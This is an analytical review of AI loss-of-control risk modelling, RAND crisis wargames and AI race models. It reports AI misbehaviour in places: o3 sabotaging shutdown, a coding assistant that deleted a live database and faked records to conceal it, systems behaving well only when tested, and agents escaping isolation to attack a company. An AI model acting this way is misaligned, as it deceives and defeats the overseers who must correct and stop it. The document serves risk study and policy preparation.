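A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, some 80 times the top of Righetti's range for an epidemic, so these percentages and his estimates concern almost entirely different events. The percentages are also based on even less evidence. Righetti's inputs include degree counts and records of past plots, and a laboratory trial can test one of his inputs. No comparable evidence exists for a catastrophe on this scale, and the forecasters disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one this large could occur.

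Experts and superforecasters gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had already released both models, so the order did not count under the question's wording.

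## Modelling loss of control without a historical record

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily restore it. Modellers have even less evidence here than in biology, where Righetti could count graduates and look up past plots. The formula used for the cyber and biological estimates, which multiplies attempts, success and harm, also fits loss of control badly.

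The formula's first term counts people who try to do damage, but there is no such group to count for loss of control. The nearest substitute is the number of running copies of an AI system. But copies share the same training, so whatever makes one fail will probably make others fail too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company runs 1,000 copies and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of escaping its operators' control in a given year. If the copies fail independently, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one escapes, but more than three rarely will. If they only fail together, the chance of any escape is 0.1 per cent, but all 1,000 would escape at once. The formula gives an average of one escape a year in both cases, though a regulator would want very different safeguards for each.

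The chance of failure is also hard to estimate, because a system may behave differently when it recognises a test. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts raised this concern at a workshop. Suppose that a fifth of systems would misbehave once deployed, and that each test catches 80 per cent of those. One pass lowers the chance that a system would misbehave from 20 to 4.8 per cent, and ten passes lower it almost to zero. Now suppose that half of the bad systems recognise every test and behave well throughout, while each test still catches 80 per cent of the rest. One pass then leaves a 13 per cent chance, and ten passes still leave 11 per cent.

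### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) breaks one catastrophe, occurring by 2070, into six premises and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The premises concern AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or scientific research.

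| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion in damage between them | 65% | 14% |
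| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

A common objection is that splitting an event into many steps makes the product too low, because people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability. A forecaster who never goes above 90 per cent can't reach more than 53 per cent with six premises, but could reach 73 per cent with three. People may also fail to raise their estimates for later premises once they assume the earlier ones, as Righetti warned his reviewers. The product also leaves out scenarios in which the catastrophe could happen even though one of the premises is false.

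Carlsmith accepts the last point. He calls his result a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two. To the other points, he replies that a short argument can hide conditions that still have to hold, and that some events do require many things to go wrong. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which multiply to 4.6 per cent. He admits this is a weak check, because he was used to thinking in six premises and had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

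The number of premises probably matters less than the two that Carlsmith put at 40 per cent. Raising both to 80 per cent would quadruple the result to about 21 per cent, and people who study AI disagree at least that much about how hard it is to build safe systems. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. In May 2022 he added a note putting his overall estimate above 10 per cent.

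The product of Carlsmith's probabilities is too uncertain for any regulator to set a limit with, and it doesn't show which AI system to hold back. The list of premises is more useful, because two officials who disagree about the total can find the premise they disagree on and revise its probability when evidence arrives. For instance, someone who now regards the first two premises as settled gets 9.9 per cent by multiplying Carlsmith's remaining figures.

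### Fault trees

A fault tree works back from a harm to its causes. The analyst joins failures with an OR gate if any one of them would be enough to cause the harm, and with an AND gate if all of them have to happen. The smallest combinations of failures that lead to the catastrophe show a policymaker where only a single safeguard prevents it.

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) uses fault trees to model how AI could repeatedly improve itself and then seize control from humanity. The paper combines these with influence diagrams, which also show where people could intervene, and argues that the diagrams can guide action even without numerical estimates. That seems right, because the estimates are the weakest part of such a fault tree.

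Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI system does serious damage only if it escapes its test environment, goes unnoticed by monitors and survives an attempt to shut it down. If each safeguard fails one time in 100, and the failures are independent, all three fail one time in a million. But suppose that one escape in ten happens because the system has obtained an administrator's password, which also lets it switch off the monitors and block the shutdown. The chance that all three fail is then at least one in 1,000, a thousand times higher. The tree includes this risk only if the analyst thinks to add the stolen password as a separate cause.

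Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume independence and rarely justify it. Without this assumption, a modeller with ten uncertain quantities has to consider 45 pairs that might be correlated. Jackson and colleagues also point out that traditional risk assessment relies on knowing in advance how a system can fail, which works much better for a reactor than for a general-purpose AI system. For example, every pathway in the 2016 paper's tree involves AI that improves itself. The tree therefore omits the serious risk that Carlsmith argues could arise without self-improvement, such as from many AI systems that compete with one another and gradually leave people out.

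Some safety engineers begin by analysing control relationships instead of failed parts. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses one such method, but its case studies concern control systems in which AI is one component. These cases offer clues about a wider loss of control but do not model it directly.

### Degrees of lost control

Lawmakers also need to agree on what they are regulating. "Loss of control" can refer to anything from a software agent that ignores an instruction to the end of the human species. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) extracts 12 scenarios from 130 earlier works, compares them by severity and by how hard it would be to stop the harm once it had begun, and distinguishes three degrees of loss of control.

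A deviation causes some harm, but less economic damage than the US government's threshold for an event of national importance. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and can be contained, but only with difficulty and perhaps at very high cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. A legislature can use this scale to attach different duties to different degrees, such as incident reports for deviations and emergency plans for bounded events. However, the scale has no category for Carlsmith's catastrophe, in which people survive but never regain power, because it is too permanent to count as bounded and falls short of extinction.

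Apollo Research considers capability tests too immature to base governance on, and suggests that policymakers start with what they can already control: where an AI system operates, what tools and connections it has, and what it may do without approval. A regulator can check all of these without estimating a probability.

The report also warns of a "state of vulnerability", in which one malfunction in an advanced system could cause a bounded or strict loss of control. Apollo Research thinks that society, once in that state, would eventually lose control unless specific countermeasures worked. That depends on how the risk changes over time. A constant risk of 1 per cent a year adds up to 26 per cent over 30 years and keeps growing towards certainty. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the total never exceeds 2 per cent. The case for delaying entry into that state is therefore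 strongest if safety research is not yet reducing the risk quickly.

### Warning signs

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, borrows a method that American intelligence agencies used in the Cold War to watch for missile launches and troop movements. Analysts first list indicators, which are behaviours that would suggest people are losing control of an AI system. They then collect indications, which are documented cases of those behaviours.

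The report lists seven indicators, with examples of each: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing a goal that the system learned by mistake, and gradual drift away from intended behaviour. In tests by Palisade Research, for instance, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. The report then uses a six-level scale to convert the evidence into a warning.

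| Level | What analysts have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that agree on one indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, deliberate concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Control fundamentally compromised, with harm at scale |

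This gives a government something to monitor and a reason to plan its responses in advance, but the levels are hard to apply. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the loss and falsely claimed that the deletion was irreversible. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count this as deception, self-preservation and scheming. As an isolated incident it belongs at level 2, but it also has three of the four features listed for level 4, and the wording doesn't make clear whether level 4 requires all four. The report doesn't assign a current level, so a government that adopted the scale would have to settle such questions itself.

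A drop in warnings is also hard to interpret. Carlsmith expects more capable systems to be better at predicting which misbehaviour people would catch, so they may produce fewer warnings whether or not they have become safer. Training that penalises lies may add to the problem by teaching a system to avoid only the lies that people detect.

### A limit on the pace of progress

In their July 2026 paper, Anterola and colleagues consider it infeasible to model the harm from AI systems that automate AI research, because nothing comparable has happened before. Automation could still make loss of control more likely, since developers might understand each new system less well. The paper therefore proposes a threshold based on speed instead of harm, which an AI system crosses if it causes AI progress to run at least five times faster than trend for at least three months.

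The numbers come from the companies' own policies. OpenAI's threshold describes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's describes two years' progress in one. Google DeepMind refers only to progress "substantially accelerating". If "several months" means three, the first two imply the same amount of extra progress:

(5 − 1) × 3 months = (2 − 1) × 12 months = 12 months

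Anterola and colleagues chose the OpenAI version because reaching it takes more capable AI, so they expect every company could accept it. But two thresholds can require the same amount of extra progress without offering the same protection. A company running at four times the trend for two years would make eight years of progress without crossing OpenAI's threshold, but it would meet Anthropic's numerical test within the first year.

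To measure progress, they would use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI builds from many separate benchmarks. An analyst first fits a trend to a company's past scores over a fixed period, either 2018 to 2024 or 2024 alone. The period has to stay fixed, because a moving baseline would rise with any acceleration and hide it. The analyst then compares the company's newest leading model with the most recent one that came out at least three months earlier:

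pace = (new score − earlier score) ÷ time between releases

Their worked example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 161 in April 2026. They compared it with Claude Opus 4.5, which was 134 days older and had scored 145, because Claude Opus 4.6 had come out only 61 days before. The 16-point gain is a pace of 43.6 points a year. For the trend, they used two older models. Scores rose from 122 for Claude 3 Opus to 138 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 357 days, or 16.4 points a year. The pace was therefore 2.66 times the trend, well below five. Comparing Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 gives 3.29, which is also too low.

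Mythos Preview would have needed to score about 30 points higher than Opus 4.5 to cross the threshold, while the whole improvement from Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4.5 was 23 points. Yet a company that kept up 2.66 times the trend for a year would make about 32 months' progress in 12 months, more than the doubling in Anthropic's policy. The baseline is rough because it rests on two models and on scores that Anterola and colleagues extracted imprecisely from a PDF. They also had to use Anthropic's version of the index, which isn't directly comparable with Epoch's.

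### The delay in the rule

The rule cannot respond until progress has been fast for at least three months. At five times the trend rate, three months brings as much progress as 15 ordinary months. The actual delay is usually longer, because analysts get a new score only when a company releases a model.

Suppose a company releases a model every three months, and progress jumps to five times the trend one month after a release. The next model reflects one month at the old pace and two at the new one, so its average pace is only 3.7 times the trend. The model after that is the first to reflect three full months at the new pace. By then the acceleration has lasted five months, and the company has made as much progress as it would have made in 25 months at the old pace. Audits and paperwork would add to the delay.

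Release dates also lag behind internal use, since a company may use a new system for research well before it publishes anything, and could postpone a release to stay under the limit. Anterola and colleagues suggest that auditors may need earlier access to prevent this. Even with perfect access, a new model's score reflects work done before that model could help, so by the time the rule responds, a more capable system is available to speed up the next round.

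They call this conservative and see that as a reason for companies to accept the threshold. It guards against false alarms, but a regulator worried about losing control would care more about late alarms. A lower trigger, such as twice the trend for three months, would respond to smaller accelerations, though more of its alarms would come from ordinary variation between releases.

The index also can't show why progress sped up. A company might have bought more computing power, for example. Anterola and colleagues would look for a matching jump in benchmarks of AI research skill. But they argue that fast progress may justify extra safeguards whatever its cause, because it leaves less time to prepare for every other risk.

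### An invented test failure

A hypothetical case shows how these tools would apply to a failure that starts in a developer's own tests. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 AI agents in a cybersecurity test, each meant to be isolated from the others and from the internet. The agents find a way to exchange messages, and 600 of them join an attack on an outside company. A week later, the developer traces the attack to its agents and shuts them down.

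Isolation fails here both between the agents and between the test and the outside world. A fault tree might represent these two barriers as safeguards that both have to fail. Before multiplying their failure probabilities, an analyst would need to check whether one weakness could defeat both.

It would also be wrong to assume that the agents fail independently. The main evidence against this is the messages, since agents that share information are not making separate decisions. An analyst should therefore treat the attack as close to one observation of how such systems fail, rather than 600. The number of participants is weaker evidence, because 1,000 agents that each had a separate 60 per cent chance of joining would also produce about 600. A model should not assume that every copy fails together either, since 400 agents did not join.

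The attack is not loss of control as defined here, because the developer can still step in. But a week is a long delay for a safeguard that a model might represent as immediate.

If the agents attacked only to get a better score on the test, a risk model that begins with an AI system seeking power over people could leave out the danger. The case would also be hard to place on the warning scale, because Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in controlled tests, and this behaviour begins in a test but harms a real company.

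The cyber calculation by Anterola and colleagues has a similar limitation. Its estimate of the added harm from internal use is close to zero because it includes only human attackers who gain access to a model. A regulator using it would need a separate estimate of what an AI system might do during testing, before anyone outside the company has access.

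## Crisis exercises for governments

Officials can prepare for an AI crisis without agreeing on how likely one is. They need to know who would take charge, what orders they could give and which companies they would have to call, and a tabletop exercise is a cheap way to find out which of these they don't know. The main example is RAND's "Day After AGI" series. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, although the games also feature less capable systems.

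Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, explain why RAND started the series. They doubt that the US government can settle its AI policy in advance, because AI's effects could be very large and nobody yet knows what form they will take. They expect policy to develop through crises instead, and want officials to have tools and plans ready for them.

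### A two-hour session

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Each run takes two hours, and players need no preparation. They act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in an emergency, while a facilitator plays the national security adviser. Players represent the interests of their assigned office but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it.

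In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on a huge cyberattack that has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. In Los Angeles, 26 people have died. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players question the expert, then discuss courses of action that their fictional staffs have drawn up. They have to decide how to act while the culprit is unknown, how to respond to the attack and how to prevent another. Their options include military action against states that may be involved and shutting down digital systems.

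The second turn is set a week later. Investigators have confirmed that AI agents carried out the attack and that nobody controls them. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown. The players review their earlier advice and decide what to recommend now. Some groups also work backwards to ask what the government could have done before the crisis began.

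In all four games, players wanted to counterattack but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic-pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Some players wanted civilians to help, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

The mix of players varied a lot from game to game.

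| Players | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former top officials | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Analysts from RAND and elsewhere made up 33 of the 50 players, and the fourth game was the only one in which every player had government experience. Smith and colleagues do not report each game's findings separately, so a reader can't tell whether officials and analysts wanted different things.

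### From notes to findings

A notetaker records each discussion under three headings: the issues that players' decisions depended on, the capabilities they wanted, and the plans, or "playbooks", they thought someone should write. RAND analysts who watched the games then compare the notes and look for common points, including needs that players only implied. For example, players asked which robots and vehicles the government could switch off without switching off everything. The analysts concluded that the government needs to know what systems are in use and be able to work with the companies that run them, and that it may also need shutdown switches and manual backups.

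That is a reasonable inference by the analysts, but another team might have heard the same question and concluded that the government needs a new legal power. Smith and colleagues do not describe checking whether a second team would draw the same list from the notes.

The report usually gives the number of games in which a point came up, which helps a reader weigh it. Players discussed the identity of the attacker in all four games, the public's reaction in two and secure communications in one. The opening summary is less careful, attributing the call for secure communications to "many participants" when the detailed account places it in a single game.

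### The wider series

The published reports cover far more than Robot Insurgency.

| Scenario or theme | Games | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China announces a $200 billion drive for AGI, and a US company claims to have it already |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Rogue AI agents attack digital systems worldwide |
| Cyber Surprise | 6 | A Chinese AI system closes off American access to Chinese networks, and cyberattacks follow |
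| Viral Uplift | 10 | An AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic |
| Societal Warfare | 7 | China exploits American anger about AI, then attacks AI infrastructure |
| Loss of control | 26 | Five scenarios |
| Economic and social effects | 26 | Two scenarios |
| Games in Europe or about it | 17 | Several scenarios |

These numbers can't be added together, because some games probably appear in more than one report. The loss-of-control set, which RAND ran between June 2025 and February 2026, includes Cyber Surprise and a scenario called Business and Civil Society, which also appears in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers an overlapping period. In autumn 2025 Girven, writing for RAND, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player-hours.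 RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* later reported "hundreds" of simulations.

The loss-of-control label is also broad. The other three scenarios in that set are Remote Control, European Energy and Geopolitics of Energy on the Korean Peninsula. RAND describes the set as preparation for a time when social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control might all collapse. The five scenarios do not include Robot Insurgency, in which people clearly lose control of AI systems.

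Cyber Surprise produced the most worrying behaviour. Faster, Please!'s *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a commentator's account of the six sessions, describes the players as strikingly willing to escalate. Many wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or exploit the remaining American access before it disappeared, although they could not tell whether China, an AI system beyond its operators' control or someone else had launched the attacks. The plot encourages this reaction by giving the United States an advantage that is about to vanish. The finding is still useful, because it suggests that experienced people may escalate under such pressure before they know who attacked them.

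*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 119 participants in the biological games gave top priority to better disease surveillance and early warning. Participants also debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on particular hostile groups. The exercise cannot show which approach would save more lives, but Righetti's model of bioterrorism could inform the debate because it separates the number of people who would attempt an attack from their chance of success.

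All the players in Robot Insurgency are on the same side, unlike those in Intelligence Rising, a game about AI races. Nobody in Robot Insurgency plays China or an AI company, so no player can refuse the committee's requests. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) discusses Intelligence Rising on the basis of 43 sessions.

### Senior officials in three European countries

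Exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France used the same two-turn method with people closer to real decisions. RAND Europe developed them with AISI and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* that 15 to 20 senior officials in each country played cabinet members.

The crisis centres on FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that criminals are using for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded its developer, so acting against the company would mean admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. In the second turn, a competitor releases the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards. Pressuring FlowGPT's developer can no longer stop the attacks, because criminals can switch to a model that no company controls.

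The European officials worried about different things from the American players, largely because their briefing was different. The Americans did not know who had attacked them, but with 26 people dead they had no doubt they faced an emergency. The Europeans knew that criminals were misusing a particular model, and spent much of their time debating whether the attacks were a national crisis or a routine problem. They wanted governments to agree in advance on what counts as a crisis.

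### What the games suggest about oversight

In the first turn of RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, players mainly tried to work out who was behind the attack, a question RAND had built into the scenario by withholding the answer. The players themselves observed that the possible responses were incompatible. If China had attacked, they would treat it as an act of war and prepare for Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If AI agents were acting alone, they would need China's help to lock down networks quickly. The players therefore looked for steps that make sense whoever is responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. A legislature could authorise an oversight body to take such steps before investigators have identified the attacker.

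Slow attribution is also a main finding of RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, but that scenario was designed to mix protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attack. Shenk and colleagues do not highlight attribution among the main issues from the biological games, in which the virus escapes by accident. The choice of scenario probably explains much of attribution's prominence in the other games.

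**Authority to act.** RAND's designers also supplied the idea of a shutdown, as one of the options in the first turn, but the players raised the doubts about it. In every game they questioned whether the United States could shut down vehicles, robots and control systems on a large scale, and they asked for ways to target the riskiest ones. They pointed out that many of the machines come from abroad, so the government would need foreign manufacturers to cooperate. Some suggested that shutdown switches must be physical, because an attacker who controls the software could disable any other kind. Two groups also raised security and civil-rights concerns about putting such switches in many products.

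These discussions were mostly about what the government could do in practice. Smith and colleagues do not establish which agency could lawfully order a shutdown, a question better answered by a lawyer than by another game. The Societal Warfare games also suggest that state and local officials may face an attack first, without clear channels to federal agencies or enough knowledge of the systems involved.

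Governments also face the separate problem of deciding when to use emergency powers. The 26 deaths in the first turn of Robot Insurgency would not by themselves reach the casualty threshold in California's and New York's laws. A government that waited for that threshold before using emergency powers might act too late. The European officials' request for agreed escalation thresholds seems to have come from their experience in the exercise, since they made it after losing time debating what they were facing.

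**Access to developers.** In the European exercises, the officials had no reliable way to test FlowGPT, so they had to depend on what its developer chose to tell them. The designers built that dependence into the scenario, so it is not evidence of how real developers behave. The officials' proposed remedy is more informative. They suggested that governments could use public funding and procurement as leverage to obtain information. This would work only with companies that want public money, and it would do less in the second turn, where the competitor's weights are already public.

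American players reached a similar conclusion from a scenario that didn't centre on a developer. They noted that most people with the necessary AI expertise work for private companies, and that investigators would need data from whoever owned the affected networks. In Cyber Surprise, players did not know how far comparable American models had progressed. The reports on Societal Warfare and on economic effects both recommend that the government be able to see or evaluate advanced AI systems for itself. Agreement across different scenarios is stronger evidence than repeated findings from one scenario, although the same organisation ran all the games and asked players in each what capabilities they lacked.

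**Communication when networks fail.** In one Robot Insurgency game, players recommended working with companies, allies and civil society, then realised that the rogue agents had probably compromised the telephone and internet systems needed to do so. Nobody had told them this, but it followed from the briefing. The game did not test the problem, since the players could talk to one another throughout. A government could test it cheaply by taking away the players' phones and computers and seeing whether they can still reach a power company.

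**Coordination with allies and rivals.** Once they knew that AI agents were spreading worldwide, all the Robot Insurgency groups wanted international cooperation, including with China, an almost unavoidable response to a global threat. The more specific proposal was to set up a private channel with China beforehand, so that both sides would already understand the danger. European officials were divided over whether to share intelligence only with a few trusted partners or more widely, including with potential adversaries. They also found international negotiations too slow for the crisis. But they all played members of one cabinet, so this judgement reflects their experience and the scenario's timetable more than any negotiation during the exercise.

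### What a game can support

RAND makes modest claims for the method. Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness", and Smith and colleagues argue that games are useful when nobody yet knows which factors matter in a problem. On that view, a game succeeds if it reveals a need that planners had overlooked, so it matters little that the Robot Insurgency scenario was set in late 2025 or early 2026 and no attack on that scale happened.

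Short games with many different people suit this purpose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each player independently has a 5 per cent chance of thinking of the communications problem. The chance that at least one person in a group of 12 raises it is

1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46

With 50 players, the chance is 92 per cent. One mention is enough, because other people can then judge the idea on its merits. Secure communications should not be dismissed just because only one group in four brought them up. However, extra games help much less if the players share a blind spot, and RAND did not select its players at random. It invited people from relevant agencies, people recommended by invitees or by RAND's own AI experts, and policymakers who had already shown an interest in AI. Sceptics may have been less likely to attend.

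The same games are poor evidence of how common a view is. Even if the groups had been a random sample, a point that arose in all four games could have a true rate as low as 40 per cent, and a point that arose in only one could have a true rate anywhere from under 1 to 81 per cent. These figures use the Clopper–Pearson method, which Anterola and colleagues used for cyber tests. RAND also changed the scenario slightly between runs to sharpen the discussion, so the four games were not exact repeats.

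Girven claims that the sessions form a growing body of evidence on how people reason about AI under deep uncertainty, including how the quality of their decisions changes as technology speeds up. To support this claim, RAND would need a way to measure decision quality and groups that faced the same crisis at different speeds. The 52 runs he counted covered nine scenarios, an average of about six runs per scenario.

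Without a comparison group, the designers can't show that a missing capability caused the players' difficulties. An older game, described in the U.S. Naval War College's *Navy Private Sector Critical Infrastructure War Game Report* (2017), came closer to an experiment. Its designers stated in advance that they expected the answers to depend on a cyberattack's effects, its target and who carried it out. They found that attacks on the civilian nuclear sector, and on sectors with strong links to the rest of the economy, were the most likely to escalate into a national security incident. RAND could have told two Robot Insurgency groups that China was responsible and two that AI agents were, and compared their advice from the first turn. Smith and colleagues propose something similar for future runs, in which players may be able to identify the attacker quickly or start with better-protected infrastructure.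 If players who could identify the attacker quickly struggled just as much, the case for investing in attribution would be weaker.

Players also don't have to live with the consequences of their advice. A committee member who recommends shutting down part of the power grid in a game does not have to deal with hospitals losing electricity. The results therefore show what informed people would consider, but are much weaker evidence of what a real cabinet would do. Similar findings from other institutes strengthen the evidence a little. Harding and Dickson report in *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* that American policymakers in a separate set of games about destructive cyberattacks had no coherent framework for thinking about cyber conflict.

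There is little sign so far that the exercises have changed anything in government. Neither Smith and colleagues nor the published summaries of the later games and the European exercises mention any plan, budget or rule that changed because of an exercise. Officials may have made changes privately, and participants may be better prepared even if no document changed. RAND could find out by asking participants' agencies a year later which of the missing plans now exist. Governments' pandemic exercises before COVID-19 offer a harder test, because a real crisis followed.

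### Working back from a disaster

In a pre-mortem, people assume that something has gone badly wrong and work out how it happened. In October 2026, researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center published one on terrorism that uses AI. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote it, explains it in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* in the Harvard Gazette. The team considered an attack that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They hoped to help prevent such an attack or, if one happened, to better inform the debate afterwards so that governments could prevent the next one.

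Casper expects the attackers to use either a closed model with poor safeguards or a model with downloadable weights, which rules out only well-protected closed models. He thinks a developer that uses all the available safeguards on a closed model can make it very secure against consistent misuse. If he is right, a regulator would gain more by bringing careless developers up to that standard than by asking more of the best. Neither approach does much about open weights. According to Casper, removing a model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars at most, and a search of Hugging Face, a site where people share models, turns up 15,000 that someone has already modified to stop them refusing requests.

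He also predicted that an open-weight system would match the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026, because open-weight systems tend to trail closed ones by about six months. Anyone can check this prediction against test results, which is not possible with most findings from tabletop exercises.

Assuming the disaster has happened helps people think of causes, but it does not show how likely the disaster is. Casper says that something will happen eventually and that the risk is credible within months or a year or two, "if not now". He bases this on how AI capabilities have spread, and says he is less certain about biological and chemical attacks, where there is less open research. The pre-mortem covers only terrorism, so it leaves out accidents such as the one in Robot Insurgency. The Harvard Gazette reports that during 2026 out-of-control AI agents from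 four leading developers broke into hundreds of American and Australian systems, including government systems. Researchers could check RAND's findings against those incidents if investigators published how long it took to trace the agents, who had the power to stop them and what information the companies shared.

### The companies' own planning

On 9 October 2026 Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were also privately working through what the public and politicians would do after a catastrophic AI event. They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. According to NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*, the scenarios include a swarm of AI agents that escapes from a company's test environment and a criminal who finds a new way to misuse an available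 model.

The planning seems to be as much about politics as about emergency response. *AI companies plot "the day after"* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a repost of an Axios article, describes the main activity as a race to educate members of Congress. The companies think new regulation has no chance of passing for now, but they want to influence the laws politicians will turn to after a disaster. They expect Democrats to try to shut AI down quickly but struggle, partly because so much of the economy depends on building AI infrastructure and people can already download many capable models.

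Little of this has independent confirmation. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* and the NDTV article both repeat the Axios story without adding their own reporting on the planning. OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises and said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. None of the articles describes who takes part in the exercises, what rules they follow or what the companies have changed as a result.

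Axios also reported that many insiders expect a major event within six to 12 months. That is far more pessimistic than the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, in which the median expert's answers implied a roughly 31 per cent chance of a deadly or very costly AI-driven event by 2035. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because Axios does not define "major event" and the survey closed in June, before many of the year's breaches became public. Axios also does not say how many insiders it asked or how it chose them. Security specialists disagree too. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens After a Major AI Disaster* quotes Greg Notch of the security company Expel, who called Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's warning of an internet-wide takeover by AI agents "far-fetched".

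If the reporting is right, the companies will have proposals ready the day after a disaster, and a government that has none may end up working from theirs. One proposal, a compulsory "kill switch" for advanced AI, already has support from both American parties and part of the industry. According to Axios, experts have questioned whether turning off all AI systems is feasible. The Robot Insurgency players had similar doubts about a general shutdown of machines and infrastructure. They asked which systems to stop first, who would give the order and whether a compromised machine would obey, and legislators could usefully start with those questions.

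## Simulating competition between AI developers and states

Everyone in RAND's Robot Insurgency games worked for the same government. An oversight body will also have to deal with competing companies and states. Each may cut safety work for fear of losing, even if all of them would prefer a slower race. Researchers have studied this problem with equations, with people playing rival developers and, most recently, with language models as the players.

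### A race between two teams

A simple version comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a capability, c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. The team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score in the race is

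c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, also matters, because when it is large, skill decides most races and a team gains little by cutting precautions. Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

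When two teams have e = 1 and µ = 2, and neither knows either team's capability, both take every precaution. A team that cut its safety level from 1 to 0.99 would raise its chance of winning by about half a percentage point. But it would also cause a disaster in 1 per cent of the races it won. Since it would win about half of its races, this loss would roughly cancel the gain.

If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half that capability. A weak team would seldom win anyway, so it has little to lose by taking more risk. The more capable team still wins, and its capability averages 4/3, so its safety level averages 2/3 and the chance of disaster is one in three.

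If each team knows both teams' capabilities, the leader sets its safety level equal to its lead, up to the maximum of 1. The other team could then draw level only by dropping all precautions. That would make a disaster certain if it won, so it has no reason to try. The leader therefore takes fewer precautions when the race is close. The table gives the chance of disaster in two particular races and on average.

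| Capabilities | Neither known | Own known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 and 1.5 | 0% | 20% | 90% |
| 1.6 and 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Average over all races | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Knowing about a rival therefore makes a close race much more dangerous and a lopsided one safer. With these values, the harm outweighs the benefit, but this isn't always the case. The next table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to other values.

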